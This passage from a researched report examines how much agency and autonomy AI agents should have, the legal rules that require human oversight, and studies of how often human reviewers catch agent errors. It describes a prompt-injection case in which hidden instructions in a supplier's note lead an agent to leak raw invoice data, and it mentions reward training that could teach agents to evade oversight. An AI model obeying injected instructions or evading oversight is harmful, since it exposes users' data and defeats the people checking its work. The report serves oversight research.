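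An average monthly loss can also obscure the risk of a rare, very large one. Suppose ordinary errors cost the office 100 euros each, or 10,000 euros a month without review, and each month there is also a 1-in-200 chance of an error costing 2 million euros, such as a mass release of confidential files. The expected loss is still 20,000 euros a month, but a typical month costs 10,000 euros, and the office loses 2 million about once every 17 years. If reviewers catch 80% of the ordinary errors but miss the rare one, the expected loss falls only to 12,000 euros a month.

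In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) therefore keep safety out of their overall reliability score. Their safety measure multiplies the probability that an agent breaks a rule by the severity of the violation, much like the formula above. They warn that combining it with other scores could hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time but causes catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. Chatrath and colleagues let an organisation require an agent to meet a limit on losses in the worst cases as well as its average target.

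Restricting agency also has its clearest advantage over review in preventing rare disasters. A reviewer may approve harmless file releases for years and then approve a harmful one out of habit. If the agent has no tool for exporting files in bulk, the office doesn't have to rely on a reviewer to catch a bulk export.

### Should any agent be fully autonomous?

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, go further than Safin and Balta and reject fully autonomous agents altogether. They collected descriptions of agents from research, product marketing, industry surveys and news reports, sorted the benefits and risks under 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety, and considered how each value is affected as people give up more control. They conclude that giving up control increases the risks to people, partly because errors compound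 over several steps and actions that seem safe one at a time can be harmful in combination. An agent that creates new code can also act outside the fixed range of behaviour that human-written guardrails cover.

The paper recalls a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people discovered the mistake only by comparing warning systems. The case is good evidence for human checks, but those people had independent information to check against. A clerk who sees only the agent's summary of a letter is much less able to catch a mistake.

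Mitchell and colleagues' argument supports the coupling less directly than it appears to, because their single scale mixes agency with autonomy. The lowest level is a program in which the model's output doesn't affect what happens next. Higher levels let the model choose between paths, call tools and decide whether to continue a task. At the highest level, a "fully autonomous" agent can write and run its own code beyond predefined constraints. On Safin and Balta's scales, an agent that could write any code but needed approval to run it would have high agency and low autonomy. A mail sorter that works unsupervised with a few restricted tools would have high autonomy, but Mitchell and colleagues would not class it as fully autonomous. Their objection therefore doesn't rule out every agent that works without approval.

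Safin and Balta cite the paper for the claim that risk rises steadily with autonomy, but its analysis finds that autonomy can bring both benefits and risks for values such as efficiency and equity. The analysis also relies on judgement rather than measured harm. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge the view that highly autonomous systems could offset human error and irrationality, or help to solve problems such as hunger. They answer that people should always keep some control, which largely restates their position. A stronger reply would show that this control prevents more harm than it causes through delay and mistakes, which depends on the catch rate.

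Anthropic reports the opposite problem, that people give models less autonomy than the models can handle, and calls it a "deployment overhang". It cites its own usage data and an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, that Claude Opus 4.5 could achieve a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Almost all turns in Claude Code are far shorter.

Anthropic cautions that the two figures aren't directly comparable. METR's figure measures how long a person would need for a task, not how long the model runs, and its tests have no real-world consequences. A 50% success rate is also far too low for an agent that updates a benefits register unsupervised. The overhang may exist in programming but not in an office where a failed attempt becomes a legal decision.

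Anthropic's advice links the amount of human review to how much an agent can affect. Even with automated checks in place, it recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems on which a service runs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people can't approve every action in a long chain, and recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen according to risk, reversibility and sensitivity, with fewer approvals once an agent has proved reliable. This seems a better rule for a public office than a general preference for more or less autonomy, because it requires evidence about the particular task.

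### Five conditions that change the result

Safin and Balta identify five "deployment parameters" that affect what an organisation can achieve at a given combination of agency and autonomy. Changing one shifts the curves, so a design that was too risky may become viable with the same tools and approvals.

**Model capability** mainly affects the error rate. A stronger model handles ambiguous requests better and makes fewer mistakes with tools, so a task that needed approval under a weaker model may be safe without approval. But Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task, and even the newer models often failed tasks they had solved on another run. The newest models did break fewer rules in simulated customer service, where wrong charges and refunds were the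 most common violation.

Rabanser and colleagues recommend that reliability requirements rise with autonomy. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working on its own if its failures are unpredictable. Designers can therefore make an agent more reliable instead of reducing its agency, though an office can cancel out the improvement by using the agent more. For example, cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.2% still leaves 100 errors if the number of unreviewed actions rises from 10,000 to 50,000.

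**Agent architecture** covers how the system stores information, plans its steps and divides work between agents. Two agents with the same tools and approval rules can perform very differently. An agent without lasting memory might read the resident's new address in the parking letter and then, several steps later, send the reply to the old address.

**Tool fidelity** is the accuracy and reliability of the tools, which offices often inherit from older systems and cannot easily improve. If the case register still lists a unit that closed last year, even a perfect model may forward the letter there. A reviewer who consults the same register may approve the mistake, so poor data can both raise the error rate and lower the catch rate. Safin and Balta consider unreliable writing tools risky at any level of autonomy.

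**Workflow bottlenecks** limit the benefit of a better agent. An application passes through intake, verification, analysis, decision and notification, and the weakest step limits the whole process. If one official must sign every permit decision, an agent that prepares files twice as fast may only lengthen that official's queue. The pressure to clear it could then reduce the catch rate. Safin and Balta advise finding the bottleneck before choosing levels of agency and autonomy, because automating a different step may leave overall output unchanged.

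**Evaluation** is how the office finds out whether its chosen design works. Unlike the other four, it doesn't make an agent more capable. Staff first have to agree on what matters, which may be difficult if a manager cares about speed and an auditor about complete records. To measure it, they also need logs, samples of reviewed cases or known correct answers, which designers have to provide for before the agent starts work. Staff can then test the agent and replace the formula's assumed error rate with a measured one. The office also has to measure what share of errors its reviewers catch before it can tell whether it is losing 4,000 or 17,280 euros a month.

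## Where the law requires human oversight

In many regulated settings, an organisation must keep a person involved even if it finds that its reviewers catch too few errors to justify the cost. Some rules require a human decision before an outcome takes legal effect. Others require that someone can step in while the system runs, that the person affected can ask for human review, or that the organisation keeps records for later checks.

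The laws also differ in what triggers oversight duties. Under the EU's AI Act, these duties depend on what a system is for. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, they depend mainly on whether a person really took part in the decision, and under Canada's federal directive, on how much harm the decision could do. Adding a human reviewer can therefore satisfy one rule but make no difference under another. Statutes, EU regulations and court judgments bind the organisations they cover, whereas official guidance only indicates how a regulator is likely to apply the law.

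### When an agent counts as high-risk

The AI Act's oversight duties apply only to high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first is AI in products, such as lifts and medical devices, that need an outside safety check under EU law. The second is systems whose intended purpose appears in Annex III, a closed list that includes judging whether someone qualifies for essential public benefits, assessing a person's creditworthiness and selecting job applicants. A parking permit is probably not an essential benefit, so the agent that handled the parking letter is probably outside the list. But an office could easily use the same agent to sort applications for housing or sickness benefit, which could make it high-risk.

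Article 6(3) exempts some systems that Annex III would otherwise cover. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, sets out four alternative conditions: the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work that a person has already completed, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing the human assessment, or prepares for an assessment. The exemption never applies to systems that profile people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate characteristics such as reliability or economic situation.

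Mail sorting is one of the Act's examples of a narrow procedural task. The passage, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 53 Supplementing human activity and pattern recognition*, describes a system that "classifies incoming documents into categories". Recitals explain an EU law and are not binding on their own, but courts use them to interpret its articles.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) add more detailed examples. A system may sort school applications by grade or file visa documents into fixed folders. It loses the exemption if it ranks the documents, hides some of them, labels them as more or less useful, or suggests next steps. For benefits applications, the Commission draws the line as follows:

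| What the system does | The Commission's draft view |
|---|---|
| Identifies which body or official should assess the application | Outside Annex III |
| Translates the application | Exempt |
| Summarises medical reports, which the case handler must still review | Exempt |
| Flags possible fraud for a person to investigate | High-risk |
| Answers the case handler's legal questions about this applicant | High-risk |
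| Recommends granting or refusing the benefit | High-risk |

Small additions can therefore change an agent's legal status. An agent that only sends benefits applications to the right unit is not on the high-risk list, but it could become high-risk if someone has it label some applications "suspicious" to help the unit plan its day. The Commission reasons that a flag can expose an applicant to more scrutiny or delay, even if a person then investigates.

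According to the European Commission, human involvement doesn't remove an AI system's high-risk status, because it doesn't change the system's purpose. It counts only as evidence that the system's task is procedural, preparatory or an improvement to finished work. *Employment*, the Commission's page of hiring examples, describes software that gives job applicants a risk score. A person formally reviews the files, but the system is high-risk because the score heavily influences who advances. Lowering such a system's autonomy from level 5 to level 4 wouldn't change its classification, but removing the scoring function might.

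This position is sensible because any provider could otherwise escape the rules by adding an approval button. It fits less well with the exemption for medical summaries, whose main assumption is that the case handler reviews the relevant information in the reports. If busy officials decide from the summary alone, the office is relying on an exemption whose main assumption is false, and a diagnosis missing from the summary could determine the outcome.

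The draft also covers linked agents. Suppose the mail sorter passes each benefits application to a second agent that extracts the applicant's income, and a third that recommends an award. The sorter might qualify for the exemption by itself, but the Commission would assess all three as one high-risk system because their joint output materially influences the decision. The sorter would stay exempt only if it was separable and its output didn't shape how the others examined the case. That is easy to argue if the sorter delivers an unchanged letter to a clerk's inbox, but harder if the next agent uses its summary as input.

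An office that connects the agents itself may take on a provider's duties, because under Article 25 anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider. A general-purpose agent that an office buys may also count as high-risk. If the vendor presents it as suitable for almost anything, the Commission considers foreseeable high-risk uses part of its intended purpose, and banning those uses in the terms of service may not change that.

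The Commission's reading is not final. The Act required the guidelines by 2 February 2026, but the Commission published only a draft, on 19 May. In September the Commission's web page, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, still described them as a draft. A blog post by the software vendor Secure Privacy, *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* (2026), reports that the Commission intends to adopt the guidelines by the end of 2026. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Update*, still expect the guidelines to influence how regulators interpret and enforce the Act.

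Providers themselves first assess whether the exemption applies. A provider that relies on it must document its reasoning before the system enters service, register the system in an EU database and show the assessment to the authorities on request.

### What the AI Act requires while an agent runs

The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. An office that builds its own agent is usually both. Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, these people must be able to:

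- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

Nothing on this list requires a person to approve every action. Oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context, so Article 14 doesn't automatically exclude an agent at level 5, where a person only observes. But an observer who could only read logs would not meet its requirements. The products in Staufer and colleagues' Index that lack a documented stop control would probably need one before a provider could offer them for high-risk work.

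The list also affects how much agency an office can safely grant. A clerk can disregard a draft by deleting it, but once an agent has recorded a refusal and notified the resident, overriding it may require a new decision with its own legal basis. Halting in a safe state can also be difficult. If a clerk stops an agent after it has closed a case but before it has sent the letter, the register will show a decision that the resident hasn't been told about.

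Article 14 requires human confirmation before action only when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this check for policing, migration, border control or asylum if they consider it disproportionate. Even then, Article 26 bars police from making a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on a biometric match from recorded material.

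Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A clerk who needs a manager's permission to overrule the agent may lack the required authority. The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a serious risk, and tell people when it makes or helps to make decisions about them. A public authority may not use a system that is missing from the EU register. Before first use, it must also assess the effects on fundamental rights and describe its arrangements for oversight and complaints. The articles on oversight don't set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, so an office could appoint trained reviewers and still not know whether they notice errors.

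Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, which makes later checks possible. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial changes, and let the deployer monitor the system. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Six months may be too short for a public office. In Bavaria, for example, the one-year limit for withdrawing an unlawful decision may start long after the agent handled the case. Article 12 specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, so providers of other systems have to work out what an investigator would need.

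### Deadlines and missing standards

Most of these duties do not apply yet. Regulation 2026/1744 postponed them. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Some transparency rules started in August 2026, and the European Commission notes that they cover agents that interact with people or generate content.

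If a high-risk system is on the market or in service before its group's start date, the Act covers it only once its design changes significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A benefits office that introduces an agent in 2027 might therefore have until 2030, while one that introduces a new agent in January 2028 would have to comply immediately. The first office might lose the extra time if it replaces the model or adds a tool that writes to the register, because either might count as a significant change.

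Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. The law presumes that a provider that follows an official harmonised standard meets the matching requirement. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first of the standards for high-risk AI, on quality management, in October 2026, and the others were still in development. Providers can try to comply without harmonised standards, but they have to prove more themselves.

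### Can high-risk agents comply?

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that high-risk agents with "untraceable behavioral drift" cannot currently meet the EU AI Act's essential requirements. An agent drifts when its behaviour changes during use, for example because it accumulates memories or adjusts to feedback. The paper also asks when such a change stops being expected adaptation and becomes a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the system's assessed purpose.

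The Act's text supports a narrow version of this claim. Suppose a benefits agent keeps notes on past cases, and the notes gradually change which applications it recommends for refusal. If the provider can't reconstruct when or why this happened, it will struggle to show that the agent in use is still the one it assessed. An agent that changes without leaving a trace also seems to fail Article 15, which requires a system to perform consistently throughout its lifecycle, and Article 12, which requires logs that help to identify substantial modifications.

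But the Act doesn't prohibit adaptation. Article 15 expressly covers systems that continue to learn after release and requires their developers to control feedback loops that could bias them. Article 13 covers changes that the provider has planned. The claim therefore depends heavily on the word "untraceable". An agent with a fixed model version, no lasting memory and a record of every change to its instructions would largely avoid the problem. It could still give different answers to the same question, as Rabanser and colleagues found when they repeated their tests. That is a reliability problem even if the agent hasn't drifted, and the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a number.

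Nannini and colleagues studied legal texts and did not test any agents. Most of the standards they discuss were confidential drafts in early 2026, so they inferred what the final versions would have to require. They published in April, before Regulation 2026/1744 moved the deadlines and gave providers more time to solve the problem. Their conclusion is a good reason not to let a high-risk agent rewrite its own memory without records, but it doesn't show that high-risk agents in general are unable to comply.

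Their practical advice applies more widely. They argue that a provider should start with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people, instead of classifying its architecture. Such an inventory is close to a description of the agent's agency. They also identify two problems that a human reviewer can't easily solve: keeping the agent's access rights to a minimum with controls outside the model, and preventing training with rewards from teaching the agent to evade oversight.

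### Decisions that software may not take alone

The AI Act leaves the GDPR intact, so an agent that is exempt from the high-risk rules may still fall under data protection law. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The Court of Justice interprets this as a general prohibition, so it applies even if nobody objects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. When an organisation relies on contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

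Refusing someone a benefit would have the legal or similarly significant effect that Article 22 of the GDPR covers, while choosing which unit receives a letter rarely would. Under guidance from EU data protection regulators, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign whatever the software recommends. The employee must have real influence over the decision, including the authority and competence to change it.

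The Court of Justice's SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 concerned an applicant who was refused credit after the lender received a negative score from SCHUFA, a large German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in protection, because the agency could deny making a decision and the lender might be unable to explain the score.

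The judgment concerned two separate companies, so it doesn't settle every case in which an office uses its own agent. But it makes having a reviewer in name only a weak defence. If caseworkers almost always refuse a benefit when the agent gives a low score, a court could find that the score was the real decision. A high rate of agreement doesn't prove this, since the agent may be right. But the office would need evidence that its staff examine the cases.

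In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR as a list of situations in which automated decisions are allowed. The proposal would also clarify that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Regulation 2026/1744 amends the AI Act and two product-safety laws but not the GDPR, so the present wording of Article 22 stands unless the proposal becomes law.

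For loans, EU law already goes further. The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive requires member states to let consumers obtain human intervention whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of their data, even if an employee also took part. Consumers can ask for an explanation, express a view and request a review of the decision.

Section 35a of Germany's federal Administrative Procedure Act rules out full automation where discretion is involved, so an official has to make the decision before it takes effect. For example, if permit rules allow exceptions for hardship, an official has to decide whether a resident's hospital trips qualify. The section doesn't stop an agent from collecting the papers or drafting the decision for that official.

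Even when an authority may lawfully automate a procedure, section 24 of the same act requires it to consider significant information from the person concerned that the automated process would miss. The sentence about the disabled parent is this kind of information. German tax law allows tax offices to issue fully automated assessments, but a taxpayer who writes in a designated free-text field gives the office a reason to have an official handle the case. This trigger is easy to operate because it doesn't depend on the software detecting that a case is unusual.

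### Oversight that depends on impact

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making ties human involvement to the consequences of a decision. The directive is government policy, not a statute, but it binds most federal departments. It covers systems that assist an official as well as those that replace one. Before using a system, a department completes a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which assigns the system one of four levels. Level I decisions have minor effects that people can usually reverse quickly. Level II effects are moderate and probably reversible, Level III effects are serious and hard to reverse, and Level IV effects are very serious and irreversible.

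A system at Level I or II may decide without direct human involvement. At Levels III and IV, people must take part at defined points and make the final decision. This rule comes closer than the others to the argument that more autonomy requires less agency, since it permits autonomy only where mistakes do limited damage. Its weakness is that it depends entirely on the initial score. A department that underestimates the harm from a wrongly refused permit could remove the official from cases that need one.

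IMDA's framework in Singapore is voluntary and sets no such levels. It recommends human approval before high-stakes or irreversible steps. This applies to individual actions, which suits agents better than a single score for the whole system. For example, the same agent might look up a case without approval but need approval to close it. An organisation could follow this advice at every step and still breach Article 22, because a decision that seems routine and reversible to the organisation may have legal effects for someone else.

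### When only a person may refuse

Some rules treat approvals and refusals differently. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from letting software deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another competent health professional must make that judgement after considering the patient's history and circumstances. The ban doesn't mention approvals, so an insurer can let software approve requests that clearly meet its criteria. But the law also says in general terms that clinicians must determine medical necessity, which leaves some doubt about whether software may approve requests that require clinical judgement.

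An insurer can build this distinction into the agent's tools. The tool that records decisions could accept "approve" and "refer to clinician" but reject "refuse", so that the agent cannot issue a refusal even if the model outputs one. Restricting only refusals is reasonable because a wrong refusal can leave a patient without care, and the patient may be too ill to appeal, whereas a wrong approval mainly costs the insurer money.

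If software approves every easy request, clinicians may still be more inclined to refuse the ones they receive, because they know each has failed an automated check. The software's approval threshold also determines who has to wait. Insurers therefore need to check referrals as well as refusals for errors.

The AI Act doesn't make the same distinction between approvals and refusals for public benefits. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission also considers a system that only grants benefits to be high-risk, partly because a mistaken grant can lead to a demand for repayment. A family that has spent six months of housing benefit may find repayment harder than an early refusal. An office can most safely allow automatic approvals when correcting a mistake costs the recipient nothing.

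### Which tactics can meet each rule

The tactics below can help meet the rules, but none guarantees compliance. The AI Act entries apply from the dates given above, and IMDA's framework is the only voluntary one in the table.

| Rule | Trigger | Required human act | Suitable tactic |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | A high-risk system is in use | Monitor it, and be able to override or stop it | Escalation and write staging, with a stop control |
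| AI Act, Article 14(5) | Remote biometric identification produces a match | Two people confirm the match separately, unless an exception applies | Checkpoint |
| AI Act, Articles 12 and 26 | A high-risk system is in use | Assign competent overseers, monitor operation and keep logs | Checkpoints or escalation, with an audit record |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision has legal or similarly significant effects | Make the decision, or intervene on request where an exception allows automation | Checkpoint before the decision, or escalation on request |
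| Consumer Credit Directive | A credit assessment involves automated processing | Explain and review the decision on request | Escalation |
| German Administrative Procedure Act, section 35a | The decision involves discretion or judgement, or no law permits full automation | An official decides | Write staging, with the agent preparing a draft |
| German tax law | The taxpayer uses the designated free-text field | An official handles the case | Escalation |
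| Canadian directive | The system is at Level III or IV | Take part at defined points and make the final decision | Checkpoints and write staging |
| California Senate Bill 1120 | Software would deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity | A qualified clinician decides | Tool fencing and escalation |
| IMDA framework (voluntary) | An action is high-stakes or irreversible | Approve it first | Checkpoint |

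## Checkpoints and whether reviewers catch errors

When a law requires a person to decide or confirm something, the most direct way to comply is to add a checkpoint. For Safin and Balta, a checkpoint's defining feature is that the workflow always pauses there, so an auditor can tell from the workflow's design where a person had to act. But the auditor can't tell from the design whether that person read anything before clicking "approve". The protection a checkpoint provides therefore depends on the share of errors reviewers catch, which several recent studies have measured.

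### What happens at a checkpoint

Suppose the city office puts a checkpoint before the email tool. The model outputs a call that would send the parking letter, with a summary, to the unit for permit objections. The office's software shows the call to a clerk and holds it until the clerk approves, rejects or corrects it, for example by choosing a different unit.

Reviewers need to be able to do more than approve or reject an agent's action if they are to correct it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes how Amazon's Bedrock Agents service separates simple confirmation from "return of control", which lets a person change the inputs or add context before the action runs.

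The clerk also needs to see more than the pending action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file and then ask to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine. A reviewer can spot the violation only by tracing the file's contents to their source. The mail sorter could fail in the same way if it copied the parent's medical details into its summary and then asked to email the summary to a unit that is allowed to see permit letters but not health data.

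Hossain and colleagues propose a prompt that quotes the user's original instruction, shows the exact tool, file and recipient, and states the combined effect of the action in one sentence. The reviewer can open the logged events behind that sentence. A recorder outside the model supplies the details, so the reviewer doesn't have to trust the agent's description of its own work. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that prompts should also show whether someone could recover from the action.

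*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

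An approval should cover only the action on the screen. If the agent changes the recipient after the clerk has approved the email, the software has to ask again. People often grant much broader permission. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. For 43%, the rule covered an interpreter, a program that runs whatever code the agent gives it, which Anthropic considers practically the same as allowing everything. An office can avoid this by leaving out the "don't ask again" button for any action that matters.

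Safin and Balta recommend a checkpoint when designers know in advance that a step needs oversight regardless of what the agent produces. The clearest case is a decision that the law reserves for an official. Checkpoints also suit actions that are hard to undo, such as closing a case, and steps where a wrong result looks just like a right one. If the agent misreads the parking letter and proposes the entry "objection withdrawn", it may do so with high confidence, and a pause triggered by low confidence would then not occur. A checkpoint before every lookup would take up the clerk's attention with actions that change nothing.

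### The planted command

The 13.6% catch rate used in the earlier calculation comes from the largest of these studies, which Anthropic published in August 2026. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester did.

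Only 143 of the 1,053 testers stopped the command. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers stopped only 6 that the check had allowed, so adding a person to the automated check would have raised the catch rate by about half a percentage point. The remaining 110 commands would have passed both.

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one planted command, so these figures compare different people, and the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker or less careful from the start. Fatigue is still the most natural explanation for the drop, but it can't explain all the misses, because even testers near the start of a session missed more than four in five of the commands.

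In Anthropic's records of ordinary use, users reject 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. Users may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring another approach. The gap shows that people engage with plans, but it doesn't show that they find the errors in them.

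The main result warrants caution. Anthropic sells the product that performed better in the comparison, and it doesn't report how many safe commands the automated check would have blocked in the same sessions. The testers were working on code that wasn't theirs, so they had nothing to lose from a mistake. A benefits official who may have to defend a decision in court has more reason to read carefully. But a misrouted letter is harder to notice than a clearly dangerous command, so an office can't tell from this study whether its own catch rate would be higher or lower than 13.6%.

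Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, responded to Anthropic's article the next day. He agreed that constant requests for confirmation don't produce safe behaviour, but pointed out that the automated check still missed 11% of the commands. He also wanted independent confirmation of the company's separate claim that the check protects against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in material it reads. He preferred to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm, which amounts to limiting their agency.

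### Why other studies find higher catch rates

Two smaller experiments found that people stopped far more. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people who don't work in software supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve or block every action blocked 59.6% of these seven actions.

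Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and varied how the approval prompt presented the action. Participants approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests when the prompt gave a short description of the action. The approval rate fell to 43.3% when the prompt included the exact inputs, and to 32.5% when it also included the user's original instruction and a full chronological log. It was lowest, at 24.2%, when the prompt organized the same facts around the consequence of the action.

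| Study | Reviewers | What they had to stop | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers, coding | One planted command per session | 13.6% |
| Yan | 34 people outside software | 7 of 18 actions | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short prompt | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 requests | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, consequence shown | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 requests | 75.8% |

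The studies differ in many ways, but the rarity of errors probably explains much of the gap. In the two smaller experiments, between a third and a half of the requests were bad, so participants soon had reason to be suspicious. They also had nothing else to do, while Anthropic's testers were trying to finish a coding task. A clerk who approves the mail sorter's emails all day, with perhaps one error in a hundred, is more like Anthropic's testers. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main risk when violations are rare.

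Participants who saw the consequence statement also approved fewer legitimate requests, 85.8% compared with 91.7% for the short prompt. If those rates held in the earlier example, with 10,000 actions a month and 100 errors, reviewers who saw the statement would stop about 31 more errors but reject about 580 more correct actions. Their median decision would take 33 seconds instead of 16. The rates probably wouldn't hold with so few errors.

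Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the evidence at all. They did better still when it was arranged around the consequence than when they saw the full log, but that difference could be due to chance. For violations that depended on several earlier steps, there was no difference, and participants approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each display.

A better display can make reviewers more confident in an agent's wrong answers. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 people. In the first, ten of twelve attempts to work out a family's savings on aquarium passes ended with a wrong answer, although a person was supervising. One participant believed a log entry saying that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart, but the cart held only two. In the last study,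 a redesigned display helped people find errors faster but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. A clerk might accept a tidy summary of a misread letter for the same reason.

### What happens when professionals review algorithmic advice

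Long before AI agents, researchers described automation bias, the tendency to accept automated recommendations and disregard information that contradicts them. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the system didn't prompt them. A clerk who forwards the parking letter to the wrong unit because the agent proposed it makes an error of commission. If the clerk never learns about the disabled parent because the summary left that sentence out, that is an error of omission, and a checkpoint that shows only the summary can't prevent it.

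Expertise helps reviewers catch AI errors, but less than one might hope. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced radiologists' from 82.3% to 45.5%. The suggestions were simulated and wrong unusually often, so these figures don't describe any real product. Still, most of the radiologists followed the wrong suggestions even though they could see the image and were trained to interpret it.

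Advice can help overall despite this effect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI support made an accurate decision about ten times as likely, while wrong advice made the professionals less accurate than they were without it. It also reports that people defer to the software more when its output is harder to check. This is a reason for an office to put the original letter beside the summary, with the relevant sentence marked.

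In an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reviewers did not simply follow the software. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs. Some worked alone, some had advice from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and some had advice from a "generic" system that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of system they had and that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate.

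Participants followed both systems to the same limited extent. Even when the software graded one applicant two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although following the advice would have earned most of them more money. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion and say they observed no automation bias. The advice still affected decisions, as participants slightly favoured women without AI but discriminated against women when using the generic system. The fair system removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias, because participants partly overrode it to suit their own preferences.

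The stakes were a few euros and the applicants were strangers in an online task, so the result may not carry over to a bank. It does show that frequent overruling is no proof of good oversight, since reviewers may be adding their own bias rather than removing the system's. In follow-up interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also said they lacked guidance on when to override the software and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. In a summary for the Commission, EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

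### Green's critique and the replies

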